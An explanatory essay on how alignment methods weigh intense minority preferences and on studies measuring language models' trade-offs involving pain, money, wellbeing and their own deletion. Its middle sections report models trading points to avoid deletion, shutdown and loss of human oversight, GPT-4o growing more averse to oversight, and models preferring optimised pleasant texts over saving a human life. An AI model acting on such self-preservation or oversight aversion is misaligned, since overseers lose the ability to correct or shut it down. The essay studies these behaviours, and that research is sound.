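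In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study a compromise that maximises the sum but lets nobody fall below a floor. If the floor in the ten-user example is −5 and L = 8, the model can give answer A 62.5% of the time, which gives the tenth user an average loss of 5. They tested such rules on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses. Under both the plain sum and standard training, some people did worse than if the model had chosen at random. The floors prevented this but lowered the average, mostly because of a few people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's.

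Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that there is no limit to how much a method close to standard training can lose when a few people care intensely and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. They generally didn't find this pattern in their four datasets, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbots. But they estimated how much people cared from their choices between pairs, and someone who always chooses the same way could have an L of 10 or 10,000. An extreme minority would therefore be hard to see in this data.

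### A user who exaggerates

When reported intensity affects the outcome, people have a reason to inflate it. Suppose the tenth user loses 2 from A but reports a loss of 10. The sum then favors B, which leaves that user 2 units better off and the others 9 worse off in total. Clipping at 5 prevents a single false report from changing the result, but clipping at 20 doesn't. Under the worst-off rule, reporting any loss from A is enough to switch the outcome to B. Under the equal-range rule with T on the list, the tenth user can claim that A is as bad as T. Their preference for B then counts as 1, against 0.009 for the other nine together.

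Users can exaggerate even when a developer estimates their utilities from comparisons instead of asking for numbers. A user with L = 2 who answers honestly chooses A about 12% of the time. The same user could appear to have a much larger L just by never choosing A.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how much damage one such person can do. In its example, a rater who disagrees with everyone else pretends to care strongly about a feature of the responses that matters to nobody, which shifts the model towards what that rater prefers. A method that maximises the sum can therefore end up almost arbitrarily bad. Raters can also manipulate methods that put the worst-off person first.

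Under some methods, raters never gain by lying, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any such method sometimes achieves at most 1/k of the best total. As a partial remedy, they propose estimating each rater's preferences separately and taking the median for each feature. Under some extra assumptions, raters then gain little by lying, and the result approaches the best total as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow.

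In the ten-user example, though, nine users gain 1 and one loses L, so the median is a gain of 1 and the median rule chooses A however much the tenth user suffers. Standard training also resists exaggeration because it counts only which response a rater prefers, not how strongly. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that its average effect on users can be the same as picking a random rater for each question and following their choice. If raters always choose the response they prefer, none of them can gain by lying.

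A sincere report of L = 1,000 looks identical to a false one, so a rule that relies only on reports must treat them the same way. Some researchers propose payments that reward honesty, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider these often impractical. Payments would also bring back the problem that a given sum matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. For paid raters with no stake in the product, carelessness is probably a bigger problem than strategic misreporting. Raters who have to live with the result are more tempted to exaggerate.

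### Learning types of user instead of one reward

The conflict disappears if the chatbot can give A to the nine and B to the tenth. The nine gain 9 units and the tenth loses nothing, so nobody needs to know L.

Brodkey and colleagues developed a method that learns a different mix of responses for each group of users, where groups can overlap. They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The method saw one simulated choice per person, and they used the ratings to check how well it served six groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning with one mix for everyone. Serving the four coffees at random also did better than Nash learning, at 1.12. On AI-generated ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", the figures were 1.07 for the group method and 1.36 for Nash learning.

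These gains are useful, but the test involves bad coffee, which is far milder than agony, and it treats one person's rating of 8 as equal to another's. The developer also has to choose the groups in advance. Someone with a rare, severe reaction to a response may belong only to groups where nearly everyone else likes it.

Other methods try to discover the types from the data, which is hard when the comparisons are anonymous. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when disagreement reflects lasting differences between people and when it comes from forcing them to choose. If 10% of choices favour B, one user in ten may firmly prefer it, or one in five may not care and pick at random. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue that choices between two options can be insufficient to separate hidden groups, and that a third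 option or richer feedback may be necessary.

Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons are not enough to learn which response has the highest average utility. In one of their examples, a third of people strongly prefer long summaries (utility 4 for long, 1 for medium, 0 for short), a third strongly prefer short ones (4 for short, 1 for medium, 0 for long), and a third slightly prefer medium ones (1 for medium, 0 for the others). Long and short summaries both average 1.33, and medium ones average 1. But medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons with each of the others, so standard training favors them even though nobody strongly prefers them.

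By linking two comparisons to each rater, Shirali and colleagues can estimate how much people's preferences vary and partly correct DPO. But a DPO-style method guaranteed to reach the best model with enough data has to ignore the pairs on which types of user disagree, even if every type labels every pair. The tenth user's loss would show up in those pairs. Training separate reward models avoids discarding them, though it takes more resources.

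Recent methods make separate rewards cheaper by building them from shared parts. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers formal answers and another who prefers casual ones. A single reward model scores the two styles about equally and satisfies neither user. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes a model in which all users share K directions of reward and user u has a weight w for each. If d₁ to d_K are the differences between two responses along those directions, the user's reward gap is

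w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_K d_K.

These weights are good for predicting what each person will choose, but adding them up across people is risky. Doubling all of a user's weights makes their predicted choices more consistent without changing their favourites, so large weights could belong to someone who cares a great deal or to someone who clicks carefully. *Latent Preference Bandits* (2025) avoids comparing intensities by assuming that users of the same type rank the options in the same order but may use different rating scales. In its film experiments, this was enough to recommend films each person would like.

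It isn't enough when one decision affects everybody. Two patients can't have the same kidney, and a chatbot's answer to one user may help that person harm someone else. The developer then has to choose one policy for everyone. Whether that policy should protect the tenth person still depends on whether L is above 9.

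## The trade-offs language models make about pain

Anyone can test a model, however it was trained, by offering it a choice between pain and something else, then raising the intensity of the pain until the choice changes. Some testers tell the model that it will feel the pain itself, while others ask it to decide for a user who will. The difference matters because a model could strongly avoid its own pain but be careless about a user's.

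### A pain of 7 for one point

*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) uses a test borrowed from research on animals. If an animal puts up with more extreme temperatures for better food, but only up to a limit, it seems to weigh the two on a common scale. Biologists treat this as some evidence that the animal feels pleasure and pain.

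Keeling and colleagues had nine language models play a game in which the goal was to score as many points as possible. A model picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points, but picking 3 also brought "a momentary feeling of pain". The researchers rated the pain from 1 to 10 in one version and described it in words, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating", in another. Each model played 50 times at each pain level. When picking 3 brought no pain, all nine models picked it every time.

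A logistic curve describes how the choice changes with the pain rating r:

P(picks 3) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + cr))).

If c is negative, the model picks 3 less often as the pain gets worse. The switching point is r = −a/c, where the model picks 3 half the time. Since the next-best option is worth 2 points, a model that switches at 7 treats a pain of 7 and the loss of one point as equally bad.

That is an exchange rate, but it covers only one place on the scale. To find the scale's shape, we would have to vary the number of points at stake. Suppose a model would give up at most one point to avoid a pain of 4. If it would give up at most two points to avoid a pain of 8, its scale has equal steps. If it would give up as many as 17, each step is twice the size of the one before (using 2^r − 1 for a pain of r). Keeling and colleagues always put one point at stake, so their results fit either scale.

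The slope c is easy to misread as the steepness of the pain scale. These are the values for the six models that responded to the numbers:

| Model | Odds of picking 3, multiplied at each level by | Levels it takes to fall from 90% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.20 | 2.7 |
| Command R+ | 0.23 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.31 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.42 | 5.1 |
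| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 | 40 |

Only the first three switched from mostly picking 3 to mostly avoiding it. A steep slope means a model switches consistently, not that each level is much worse than the last. Developers can reduce the randomness in a model's answers, and a model with no randomness would switch abruptly even if its pain scale rose gradually. Reward models have the same problem, because they also infer strength of preference from consistency.

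Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain at every level. They may have treated even a pain of 1 as worse than losing a point, which would be reasonable because the points had no use. They may have given avoiding pain lexical priority, so that no number of points could outweigh it. Or they may have followed a rule against choosing pain, regardless of its rating. Offering a million points would help rule out the first explanation. Keeling and colleagues suspect that safety training was responsible, partly because Claude 3 Opus sometimes refused to play and objected to acts involving self-harm or pain.

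Two models avoided the worst pain on the verbal scale, "excruciating", less than the level below it, "extremely intense". Claude 3 Opus refused to play about three quarters of the time when the pain was "extremely intense", but less than a tenth of the time when it was "excruciating". Command R+ avoided pain more as it rose to "extremely intense", then went back to picking 3 when it was "excruciating". The models probably treated "extremely" as a stronger word than "excruciating".

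In another version of the game, picking 2 brought pleasure. Seven of the nine models avoided pain more than they sought pleasure, but this doesn't give an exchange rate between happiness and suffering. Developers train models to avoid harm and to pursue the user's stated goal, which was points in this game, and both kinds of training would produce the same asymmetry.

Keeling and colleagues don't offer the game as a test of whether models feel anything. Far more capable models have since superseded all nine they tested, so the results are now more useful for judging the method than for predicting what a current model would do.

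### Deletion for two points

A model might respond to the word "pain" without considering what it would mean for itself. To avoid this, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, replaced the pain with things that could actually happen to a model: shutdown, deletion, less computing power, the loss of recent capabilities and human oversight. A sixth version offered free time for picking 2. They tested eight models on all six, with ratings from 0 to 10, and sorted the 48 results into four patterns:

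| Pattern | What it required | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | A large, smooth change in one direction | 1 |
| Threshold | At least a moderate change in one direction, smooth or abrupt | 4 |
| Weak | A statistically significant change that failed those tests | 17 |
| No trade-off | Everything else | 26 |

Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that current models lack unified preferences. The 26 flat results do suggest that many models ignored the ratings, although here too only one point was at stake. The 17 weak results are harder to interpret, because the top two patterns required that the share of 3s never reverse direction between levels. GPT-4o's result in the test on lost capabilities counted as weak even though its share varied by 90 percentage points. If its true probabilities had followed its fitted curve, 50 plays per level would still have produced at least one reversal more than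 half the time.

The only adaptive result, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from the test on lost capabilities, where the prompt mistakenly defined 0 as no shutdown and 10 as the longest shutdown imaginable.

The deletion test is the most informative because its ratings were probabilities, with 5 standing for a 50% chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the extra point at a 40% chance of deletion and gave it up at 50%. If it was maximising expected value, it treated deletion as equivalent to losing between 2 and 2.5 points. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the point at a 10% chance, so by the same reasoning it treated deletion as equivalent to losing at least 10. Neither figure probably measures how much a model values its existence, because the points were imaginary and the models had little reason to think that anyone would really delete them.

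A model might also avoid deletion only to keep scoring in later rounds. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this by telling the models that it was the last round. GPT-5's response to lost capabilities was then no longer statistically significant, which they took as a sign that it had been protecting its future score. But the slope hardly changed (from −0.20 to −0.16), and with only 10 plays per level, even an unchanged slope would have been borderline significant. GPT-4o became more averse to oversight in the last round, which a concern for future points can't explain.

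Other studies also found that models' preferences are only partly consistent. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) found that what models said they preferred generally matched what they did, but their answers to wellbeing questions were mostly inconsistent when the questions were put in different but equivalent forms. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested newer models by making the main consideration in a choice stronger or weaker. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 scored 58.6% for coherence and the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3%, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more coherent.

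### What a user's shock costs

Unlike points in a game, money has value outside the game. *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) asked six models to act as a user's assistant and accept or decline offers. In one scenario, the user would receive a sum of money for taking a painful but harmless electric shock. The shock's strength ran from 0%, which the user wouldn't notice, to 100%, the most the user had agreed to bear. The price of a shock was the sum at which a model accepted the offer half the time.

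Each model also put a price on making the user wait an hour for an appointment. Dividing one price by the other removes differences in how much the models value a euro:

| Model | Shock at 50% | One-hour wait | Shock price ÷ wait price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €4.77 | €11.09 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.33 | €1.82 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €1.07 | €0.96 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €1.86 | €0.20 | 9 |
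| GPT-4o | €148.74 | €5.32 | 28 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Over €1,000 | €7.95 | Over 125 |

The models disagreed not just about money but also about how bad pain is compared with boredom. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the shock as less than half as bad as the wait, while GPT-4o rated it as 28 times as bad. Yet in Keeling's game, where the pain was supposedly the model's own, Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched from scoring points to avoiding pain more sharply than any other model. Together, the results show why a model's aversion to "its own" pain is a poor guide to how it will treat a user's. They don't conflict, because points and euros have no common unit.

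Some models' trade-offs barely depended on how intense the shock was. Llama and DeepSeek accepted about €1 for any shock up to roughly two thirds of the user's tolerance. Mixtral turned down €1,000 for a shock at 10% of that tolerance. Most of the models sometimes rejected money even when it involved no inconvenience, and some explained that such an offer looked suspicious.

Small changes in wording also changed the prices, at least for waiting. Llama's price for the hour of waiting was €0.96 in English, €6.14 in French and more than €1,000 in Chinese. Claude's price fell from €11.09 to €6.74 when the user asked in the first person. In one case, an extra space changed Gemini's answer from yes to no. Prices that depend on the language of the question can't reflect a considered view about how bad waiting is.

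These six models are also out of date, and models do better on some questions. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) cites a study by Yan and colleagues in which models' valuations of travel time closely matched people's. For decades, researchers have measured what people will pay to save travel time, so models' training data probably contains far more of these estimates than prices for electric shocks.

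### Which life would you prefer?

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) designed a test whose answers a model could not have read. They wrote 28 short life stories, varied details such as income and age at death, and asked Americans which of two lives they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs of lives before the survey results were public. The researchers prompted it to answer as a person would, so its choices are predictions about people, not preferences about its own existence.

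Two people who saw the same pair of stories agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person about 66% of the time when it answered at once and 68% when it reasoned first. It did better than a second person partly because people are inconsistent, and they chose differently about a quarter of the time when they saw the same pair again. After correcting for this inconsistency, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 picked the life most people preferred in 86% of pairs without reasoning and 92% with it.

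They also worked out how much income people and the model would trade for other things. The study measured people's trade-offs precisely enough to compare for two of these, a longer life and less hardship at work. GPT-5.4's valuations differed from people's as follows:

| | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Longer life | 45% higher | 127% higher |
| Avoiding hardship at work | 31% lower | 75% higher |

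Reasoning made the model better at predicting which life people would choose but worse at estimating how much they would trade. The researchers suggest that reasoning draws attention to the most striking feature of a story, while trade-offs between income and years may depend more on intuition. Testing only which option a model picks would miss the decline in its estimates.

The model's direct answers are very close to people's, much closer than the spread of shock prices suggested. But the study did not vary pain, and people's response to a sentence about good health was too noisy to compare with the model's. The comparison is also with an average American. On a typical pair, about 20% of people truly preferred the life that the majority rejected, so a model that follows the majority would choose wrongly for them. Most importantly, the method depends on checking the model against people,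 and nobody has reliable data on human trade-offs for the worst pain.

### A zero point for functional wellbeing

*AI Wellbeing* (2026), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, studies what models prefer for themselves. Richard Ren and colleagues define functional wellbeing by how a model behaves and take no position on whether it feels anything. They inserted records of two conversations into a model's context as if it had taken part in both, then asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". They did this with 56 models, using images and audio as well as text.

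To turn the choices into scores, they used a Thurstonian model, a relative of the Bradley–Terry model. Each experience has an average value μ and a spread σ, and the chance that a model prefers A to B is

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. They also estimated a zero point between good and bad experiences. These are some of the scores on the Center for AI Safety's project page:

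| Type of conversation | Score |
|---|---|
| Positive personal reflection | +2.30 |
| Writing good news | +1.09 |
| Coding or debugging | +0.70 |
| Doing tedious tasks | −0.33 |
| User makes violent threats | −1.33 |
| User in crisis | −1.34 |
| User attempts a jailbreak (tries to get round the safety rules) | −1.63 |

Choices between pairs can't establish that a jailbreak attempt is five times as bad as a tedious task. As with reward models, they don't fix a zero point, and the relative size of the gaps between items depends on the assumed shape of the errors, here a bell curve.

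Comparing bundles of experiences can help show whether the scores measure how good or bad each experience is or only rank them. If the scores add up, five tedious tasks (−1.65 in total) should be about as bad as one jailbreak attempt (−1.63), and a model should have no clear preference between them. Adding an experience to a bundle should also make the bundle better if the experience scores above zero and worse if it scores below. According to *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), Ren's group compared bundles, and the results suggested that the scores are cardinal rather than just a ranking.

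So the equal units may not come entirely from the formula. But they would still be units of stated preference, like the utilities that economists derive from choices between lotteries. Williams argues that such choices show only that a model behaves "as if" it used a common currency. We would need evidence from inside the model to show that something like the score produces its choices.

Ren and colleagues predicted twelve models' preferences from their internal activity with 82.9% accuracy, almost as well as from the scores themselves (84.6%). Gilg and colleagues (2026), whose work Williams describes, strengthened a similar signal in Gemma 3 27B, which made the model choose tasks it would otherwise have rejected. The same intervention failed in a larger model, and removing the signal from Gemma hardly changed its normal choices, so the signal is at most part of the mechanism behind those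 choices.

Ren's group also asked models to rate each conversation from 1 to 7. The ratings had an average correlation of 0.47 with the scores, and the correlation was stronger in larger models. In another test, they told models that they could end a conversation at any time. Models tended to end the ones with low scores, though the strength of this relationship varied widely between models. This behavior resembles an animal escaping from something painful, but Williams points out that a model might just have learned which conversations are inappropriate.

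The score of −1.34 for a user in crisis might mean that such conversations are bad for the model, or that the model recognises that they are bad for the user. Researchers at Anthropic found patterns for emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that make it hard to tell which. The model had separate patterns for the current speaker's emotions and the other speaker's, but it used the same ones whether the current speaker was the user, the assistant or a character in a story. The patterns also tracked severity, shifting as the dose in a message about taking a painkiller rose from safe to dangerous.

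*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) cites a "pain direction" that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found in 25 models. This direction may be more specific to the model, since it responds to harm aimed at the model itself, such as repeated rejection of its work. If it also responds to a user's pain, training models to have high wellbeing scores without separating the two responses might teach them to avoid distressed users instead of helping them.

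The most extreme trade-off came from texts that Ren's group optimised to be as attractive to models as possible, such as one describing warm sunlight, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. In contrived settings, models chose such a text over saving a human life, and the Center for AI Safety's *New Research on AI Wellbeing* adds that they preferred cozy afternoons to curing cancer. It would be alarming if a model acted on these preferences. But the optimisation searched for whatever wins a forced choice, so it may have found texts for which the score no longer measures anything like wellbeing. However, the texts also raised models' ratings of their own happiness, which is some evidence that they affect more than the forced choice.

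The center's index for comparing models doesn't measure intensity. It is the share of conversations that aren't confidently negative, so a mildly tedious task can lower a model's result as much as the worst experience in the test. Larger models did worse on the index than smaller ones from the same developer, but we can't tell from the index whether their negative experiences were more severe or just more frequent.

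### Severity in the developers' own rules

Developers could settle some of these trade-offs in the documents that set out how their models should behave. Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should consider how severe a harm is, how likely it is, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and whether the people at risk have consented. Under the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, models must not help with certain very severe harms, such as torture and the creation of biological weapons, and should take particular care over actions they can't undo. Neither document sets an exchange rate between harms, such as how many mild harms equal a severe one.

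Anthropic comes closest to specifying a scale in an example about misuse, where it says that some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one requester in a million would cause harm. If each of the other 999,999 people loses a benefit of 1 when Claude refuses, refusing is worthwhile only if the harm is greater than 999,999. The example therefore implies a very steep scale for some harms, but Anthropic leaves Claude to judge which ones.

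Both companies also have absolute prohibitions, which resemble lexical priority because no benefit can outweigh them. But Anthropic's apply only to Claude's own actions, so Claude must never help build a weapon capable of mass casualties, though it doesn't have to put preventing such weapons above everything else. A prohibition on actions avoids the strangest results of lexical priority, such as devoting all resources to a tiny chance of preventing agony.

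Explicit exchange rates would let outsiders check whether a model followed them, and would prevent a user's language from changing the rate for an hour's wait a thousandfold. A model left to its own judgment would still have implicit rates if its choices were consistent. If they weren't, its answers would depend on how the question was worded.

Analysts of animal welfare have estimated that excruciating pain is anywhere from about 50 to 100,000 times as bad as hurtful pain, so a developer who built either figure into a model would be applying a guess to every conversation. At the higher figure, a user who claimed to be in agony could justify almost any request. Case-by-case judgment can take account of how believable the claim is, whether the person has consented and whether there is a safer way to help.

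Because the evidence is so weak, I expect a fixed rate to do more harm than good for now. Developers can still test a model's judgment without one. A model shouldn't accept less money for a stronger shock, or become less cautious when pain is described as "excruciating" instead of "extremely intense". Nor should its answer change because the same question is asked in Dutch. These tests require knowing only which pains are worse, and several of the models above would have failed them.

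Developers could also publish the points at which a model switches in a standard set of cases, with several stakes for each pain, so that people could see the shape of the scale and object to it. When the pain would be the user's own, an assistant can ask what the user would accept. It can't ask an animal or a stranger outside the conversation, so the model's implied rate determines how much their pain counts.
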